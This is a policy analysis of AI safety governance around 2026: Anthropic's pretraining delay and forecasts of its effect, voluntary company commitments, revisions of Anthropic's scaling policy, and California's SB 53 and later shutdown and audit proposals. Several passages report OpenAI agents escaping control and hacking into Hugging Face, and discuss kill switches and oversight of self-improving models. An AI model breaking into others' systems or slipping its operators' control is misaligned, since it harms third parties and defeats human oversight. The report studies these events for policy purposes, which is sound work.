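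However, Leicht expected AI to cause medium-sized harms before catastrophic ones, and thought these would raise awareness even without a campaign. The Hugging Face incident largely had that effect. If he is right, some of the political effort of 2023 went into raising awareness that would have grown anyway. He conceded that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without such warnings.

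Early work may still have improved how people responded to the alarm. A week after the staff letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation that they wrote in about a week. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had recently published a long plan for an international slowdown. One of the new proposals was to limit the models that companies may use for AI research, and Amodei's waiting period in November was a version of the same idea. That doesn't prove he took it from them, but the "early leverage compounds" claim needs links of this kind between one step and the next.

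### How much time the delay buys

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

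The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. Computing power and research effort improve the models, and better models do more of the research. The forecasters compare when the simulation reaches milestones with and without a policy. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so each comparison gives a wide range of answers, and the forecasters report the middle one. The effect of Anthropic's delay is small because only pretraining stops. Researchers can keep running experiments with existing models, so the delayed model can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

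The group and others using its model have made similar estimates for stronger measures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
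| The same | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on the share of computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement (an "intelligence explosion") | About a year |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last row is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The other figures are Lifland's. The waiting periods have a larger effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model and slow research. The estimates assume that companies maintain the waiting periods throughout. Their effect is still limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly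 worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he says would make a large difference.

Nobody can check such a model against the past, since no AI has yet automated all of AI research. Its exact figures deserve little trust, but its ranking of the measures is more believable because it follows from how much research each one stops.

Critics have used these small numbers to dismiss Anthropic's steps. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised his earlier comparison of Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote that slowing to 85 km/h rather than 50 would have been more accurate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American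 lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

Still, a company can make its weights much harder to steal in six weeks even if its other research continues, and the delay in capabilities doesn't measure that benefit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 14%. That is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on safety research working as well as the model assumes. If it does, the 100 employees Anthropic moved to safety work may matter more than the date it starts pretraining.

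Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

### Why the companies changed course

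Public opinion alone explains little, because most Americans already wanted slower AI in 2023. That April, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of US adults supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while the pollster YouGov, using other wordings, found 58 to 61% in favour. In July 2023, a YouGov poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% would rather slow AI development down and 8% would rather speed it up. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules.

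Answering these poll questions commits respondents to nothing, and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation. But the majorities are too large to be explained by wording alone. They made little difference for three years, probably because few people cared enough about AI to vote on it. By September 2026, with the midterm elections 51 days away, the subject seemed more urgent.

Four causes could account for the companies' change, and they overlap.

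| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | Amodei's first stated reason, and the staff letter's main concern | Whether companies slow down most when their own measurements show the greatest acceleration |
| The Hugging Face incident | Amodei's second stated reason; two companies paused tests over the summer | Internal plans to slow down that date from before July |
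| Campaigning | The essay came four days after Coxon's posts and borrowed the staff letter's title | Messages showing that executives feared losing staff or facing a harsher law |
| Commercial interest | The proposals could also bind Anthropic's rivals | Whether a company keeps to a delay after a rival overtakes it |

Incidents have the clearest effects. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's September delay followed another breach. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because no incident prompted it, but faster progress is a likely reason. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

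The commercial evidence is mixed. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record eleven days before it announced the delay, so the announcement could not deter those first buyers. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, which at least suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be ruinous. But OpenAI gave up the chance to raise money through a flotation in 2026, and Altman said that it had too much safety work to do. In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture. The companies have since taken some voluntary steps, though not very costly ones.

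Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, so this alone can't explain why it came in 2026. The timing was probably due mostly to two new developments, accelerating progress and escaped agents. Campaigning more plausibly influenced the form of the response, including the language of "pacing" and the proposals that were already available. Similarly, European groups campaigning against genetically modified crops were already in place when mad cow disease frightened the public.

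### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not decide any of this. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the September essay. Amodei wants the government to require the tests that Anthropic already runs, and Anthropic can revise its voluntary promises whenever they become inconvenient.

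Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are heavy. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic itself matches the engineers' salary, the evaluator depends on the company for income. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

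This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary evaluators permanently, but a weaker reason to refuse them now, since they could give a later regulator experience and evidence to start from. Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, and the legislation he outlined in November would let officials block Anthropic's own models.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) explains that the nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or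 property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

A judge may well hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general business law. But if the case survives its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could contain evidence about why the companies slowed down. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint also uses the companies' own warnings against them. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a statement Anthropic made to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

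## Voluntary safety promises by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their training runs voluntarily and can end the delays when they choose. AI companies have made such voluntary promises since 2023. If early leverage grows over time, the promises should gradually become rules. Sceptics would expect companies to drop the promises once keeping them becomes expensive, after governments have relied on them for years.

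### What the companies promised

Of the main promises since 2023, only OpenAI's restructuring conditions name a public official who can take the company to court.

| Promise | Who signed | Main content | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight promises, including testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-made content | Nobody | None specified |
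| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and don't build or release models whose risks exceed its limits | Nobody outside the companies | None specified |
| Company frameworks, from September 2023 | 12 companies | Stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous | Mostly the company itself | None, unless a law requires the framework |
| OpenAI's restructuring conditions, October 2025 | OpenAI | A charity's safety committee can stop a release | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Legal action |
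| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Auditors the companies hire | None specified |

The companies that signed voluntary commitments in 2023 agreed to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a law covering those issues.

The Seoul commitments promised more. Companies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies that have now adopted one, so some signatories never did.

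Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through xAI) signed the 2026 accord, a one-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, did not. After that summer's hacking incidents, the signatories promised to stop their systems from getting into other people's computers in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already doing some of the things in the accord or had promised them before (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

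### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

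These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the 11 companies with a zero for security develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the commitments changed what companies did.

A high score doesn't guarantee safe practice either. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, the top scorer, ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

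Nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company has broken a voluntary promise. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, in a letter organised by PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and the dispute went no further.

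### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that had to be ready before the company's models became dangerous enough to need them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

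| Version | Added | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels and the implied promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research | – |
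| 2.2, May 2025 | – | The next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review in some cases | The implied promise to pause; the commitment to security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause if it wants to; power for its oversight trust to request outside reviews | – |

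Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one.

The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic admits in it that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" and describes the new roadmap's targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals lagged. It now promises weaker ones, and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

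Its main reason is that if Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also explains that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the trials finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but concluded that such ambiguous evidence would not. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to admit reaching a threshold if it would then face a costly pause.

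Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the commitments he considers abandoned, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls that Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The policy did contain exceptions, but Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. They disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise the company would not honour.

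The timing supports the critics. The old policy would have required Anthropic to publish a full argument that it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. The year before, when compliance was still manageable, Anthropic had kept a demanding promise by introducing the safeguards it had planned against chemical and biological weapons. It changed the policy when compliance threatened to slow the company down.

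The new parts have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of its roadmap goals, a better way of finding holes in its safeguards, almost three months early. Outside review has also led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

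Five days after that review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. A company that still had to pause on reaching the threshold might have waited for firmer proof. The rewrite may therefore have made Anthropic more candid about danger while reducing what it must do in response. The announcement also appeared in a share prospectus, where American securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements, so it carried more legal weight than the policy.

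Anthropic delayed a training run later that month, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, critics of Anthropic published *The MisAnthropic Statement* ahead of the company's stock market flotation. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while racing to build self-improving AI, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement.

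Anthropic weakened its safety promises, but it is mostly unfair to say it did so quietly, since it published the February changes with a long explanation. Version 2.2 was quieter. It narrowed the next security standard by changing a footnote, in the same month that Anthropic put the standard into effect.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree about what rules it should follow. The signatories also accuse the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill gives this accusation some support. The bill would have overridden so much state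 law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

### A promise with legal force

OpenAI's conditions came from charity law. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a business that capped investors' returns, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the business.

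State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop one from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it had its headquarters, could both have blocked the plan. OpenAI was also in a hurry because much of an investment led by SoftBank depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025. In May, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the two officials let a revised plan go ahead.

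Under the attorneys general's conditions, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order the company to hold back a model, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

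Critics, including Public Citizen, replied that almost the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's control might mean little. OpenAI also removed the caps on returns. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. The old arrangement would have given the public far more if OpenAI became as profitable as its founders had imagined. The safety committee's powers also did not prevent the Hugging Face breach nine months later.

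The case is still good evidence that early choices can create leverage. OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, when hardly anyone was thinking about regulating frontier AI. Ten years later, that choice gave two state attorneys general a power that no AI law had given them, although much of that power lasted only as long as OpenAI needed their consent. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, though its charter includes a public purpose, so no attorney general had similar power over its change of policy.

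### A draft for law or a substitute for it?

Voluntary promises can help a law pass by showing legislators that a rule is workable. Anthropic wrote a safety framework in 2023, the Seoul signatories agreed to write their own in 2024, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have one. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for these laws, but Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for them.

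Promises can also make a law seem unnecessary. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000, using pollution as their case. For illustration, suppose a law would prevent 10 units of harm and campaigners would have to spend 6 to get it passed, for a net gain of 4. If companies then promise steps that prevent 5 units, the law would prevent only 5 more. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners give up. The public gains 5, slightly more than it would have gained from the law alone. But if the companies keep only half of their promise and nobody can tell, the public gains only 2.5 and still has no law. A voluntary promise is therefore much safer to accept when outsiders can check it, and Wang and colleagues also recommend outside checks.

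The American guidelines on recombinant DNA worked as a substitute in this way, and the 2026 accord may do the same. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that time, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The same article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and that he and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

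International promises have been no firmer. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about AI's risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. Companies made their commitments at the next summit, in Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The organisers had by then dropped "safety" from the event's name, and the following summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about AI's impact.

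On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Until there is an agreement, the search for one is a reason to delay a law.

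The White House accord, however, includes a line leaving open the possibility that its steps will eventually be worth codifying as binding rules. Its terms have already become more specific. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As long as Trump opposes legislation, the line about codifying these steps is more likely to help a later Congress than this one, and only if the audits produce something that legislators can read.

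## California's AI safety laws, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has allowed California to fine large AI companies that break their own published safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a much stronger bill. A year after signing it, he asked for measures as strong as the ones he had vetoed, and the proposals made in response went further. This is the strongest AI case for the claim that early leverage leads to more leverage later, but only some of these steps are law.

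| Date | Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 1047: safety tests, yearly audits and a way to shut models down | Newsom vetoed it |
| June 2025 | Expert report on frontier AI | Advice |
| September 2025 | SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports | Law since 1 January 2026 |
| September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405: standards for AI auditors | Law, but neither requires a developer to have an audit |
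| September 2026 | Executive order on AI safety | Binds state agencies only |
| November 2026 | Recommendations for mandatory standards, testing and shutdown powers | Advice |
| 7 December 2026 | AB 1, SB 27 and other bills | Proposals |

### A veto that led to an expert report

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its main provisions would have required developers to test such models for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and undergo an outside audit every year (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Both houses passed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but too stringent, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.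 He also objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. He could have done so without any bill, but vetoing one that had passed both houses gave him a reason to offer an alternative. The failed bill probably led to the expert group.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report neither backed nor opposed any particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check what they publish, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of AI incidents.

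They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. An OpenAI model now outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Nine months of waiting did bring knowledge, as sceptics of early rules would expect, but much of it came from what companies chose to publish, and they published little. On an openness index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks.

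### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and oil

One of the report's eight principles is that early design choices create path dependence. The main example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community who trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 commercial providers, governments and many others depended on the network, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that its security flaws had become locked in.

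They may be right, but they don't show that a safer design was available at a cost people would have accepted, which is the standard Liebowitz and Margolis set in the typewriter debate. The report itself says that the early design also made a global network possible. Its damage estimates are hard to reconcile, because it puts the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

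The tobacco example is stronger. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The companies' own research supported it, but they paid for publicity that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and opposed tougher warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. In 1998 they settled with the states for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

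Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should verify it. The history is also a reason to doubt that a weak first law will lead to a strong one, because weak federal regulation of tobacco overrode stronger state efforts and made later regulation harder.

Oil companies also knew early that their product was dangerous. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast warming fairly accurately while the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have helped governments act sooner. This is less convincing, because academic scientists were making similar projections at the time, and governments lacked the will to act more than they lacked evidence.

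The report's shorter examples, including seat belts and building codes, are all rules that worked. It includes no early rules that proved too strict, such as Europe's rules on genetically modified crops. The report can therefore show that waiting sometimes does great harm, but not how often acting early is the worse mistake.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as a response to the expert report. The law reflects the report in covering public disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports. The main recommendation it leaves out is outside checks. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened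 the bill and that an earlier draft had included audits.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain, according to a California Assembly analysis. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them.

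This still gives the company's promises legal force they did not have before. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general can take a company to court, whereas no official had the power to decide who was right when British parliamentarians accused Google of a similar lapse in 2025. However, the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation (Skadden, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*), which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold.

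The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. This fits Collingridge's advice, since it makes officials more likely to notice mistakes. But changing the law still takes a vote of the legislature.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois now have laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

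The vetoed SB 1047 seems to have spread the idea of AI safety legislation to other states, and SB 53 then gave them a version that a governor would sign. New York and Illinois did not simply copy SB 53. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, and Bommasani and colleagues mention that Illinois was already considering one. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted a dozen AI safety bills in nine states that year and described them as a comeback for SB 1047. SB 53's influence is clearest in the final text of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's.

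Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, so the laws suited it. This helps to explain why these laws passed and others didn't, though it doesn't make them bad laws.

### Transparency first, binding rules later

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defended this sequence, in which developers first disclose their safety tests and report incidents, and legislators later use that evidence to write precise rules. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know exactly how these risks would appear or how to test for them. A detailed law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. He says this has happened with Anthropic's own framework, where requirements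 that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort of complying. A company can rewrite its framework more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

He thinks the time to regulate has now come. He proposes a system like the one for approving aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. But he worries that policymakers' current actions are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. This is a serious problem for his strategy of disclosing first and regulating later, which works only if the regulation comes in time.

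The strategy also depends on disclosure laws giving legislators the evidence they need, and SB 53 has done this poorly so far. Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unexpected hacking ability, and he does not credit any report filed under the law. The law also did not apply to the most important incident of the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports this gap in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and says Wiener now calls it a mistake. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is closer to what happened.

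Even reports that the law does cover may not reach the public. The bill text, reproduced by Sidley, exempts incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally from California's public records law. There are good security reasons for this, but it means that outsiders can use SB 53 mainly to check whether companies publish what they promised, and can learn much less from it about how dangerous the models are.

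A review from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step towards better evidence about AI's risks. They say California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Almost a year after the law took effect, they treat basic questions as open, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports, and they expect the answers to shape California's approach for years.

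Three of the review's authors, including the lead writer, Scott Singer, had worked on the 2025 report that first proposed this approach, so the review is not independent. Their later careers show that California's early steps helped create a group of people who understand the subject. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. But another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and one of the review's advisers has moved to OpenAI, so companies can also benefit from the expertise that early policy work creates.

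### From voluntary audits to shutdown powers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations" to assess AI models. Using one is voluntary, but if someone later sues the developer, a court can consider the assessment. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence. Moses stresses that neither law requires developers to have an audit. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria, so no certified auditors exist yet.

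On 18 September Newsom went further with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told agencies to speed up work on both laws and advise him within two months on four possible changes. These were placing auditors inside AI companies, having auditors verify the frameworks SB 53 requires, creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, and extending incident reports to cases where developers lose control of a model.

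The response to the order came on 18 November. It is only advice, but it recommends more than the order had listed, including standards set by the state and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Readers can compare it with the two earlier texts using the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | November 2026 recommendations (not law) |
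|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | All AI developers, for the baseline standards |
| Main duties | Test for catastrophic risks; write and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Meet standards set by the state; report more kinds of incident |
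| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | No audits; confidential risk summaries go to the state | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | Developer must have a verified way to shut the model down; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Self-improvement | No limit | No limit | The state can cap it |
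| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations, where harm or an imminent threat results | Up to $1 million per violation | For legislators to set |

### Would the incidents have been enough?

The 2026 proposals may owe little to the earlier laws. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the governor's change of mind as a response to public alarm after the summer's hacking incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that at about the same time, in August, OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law it had opposed. The kill switch, the safety tests and the audits had all been in SB 1047, so Newsom didn't need two years of experience with milder laws to come up with them.

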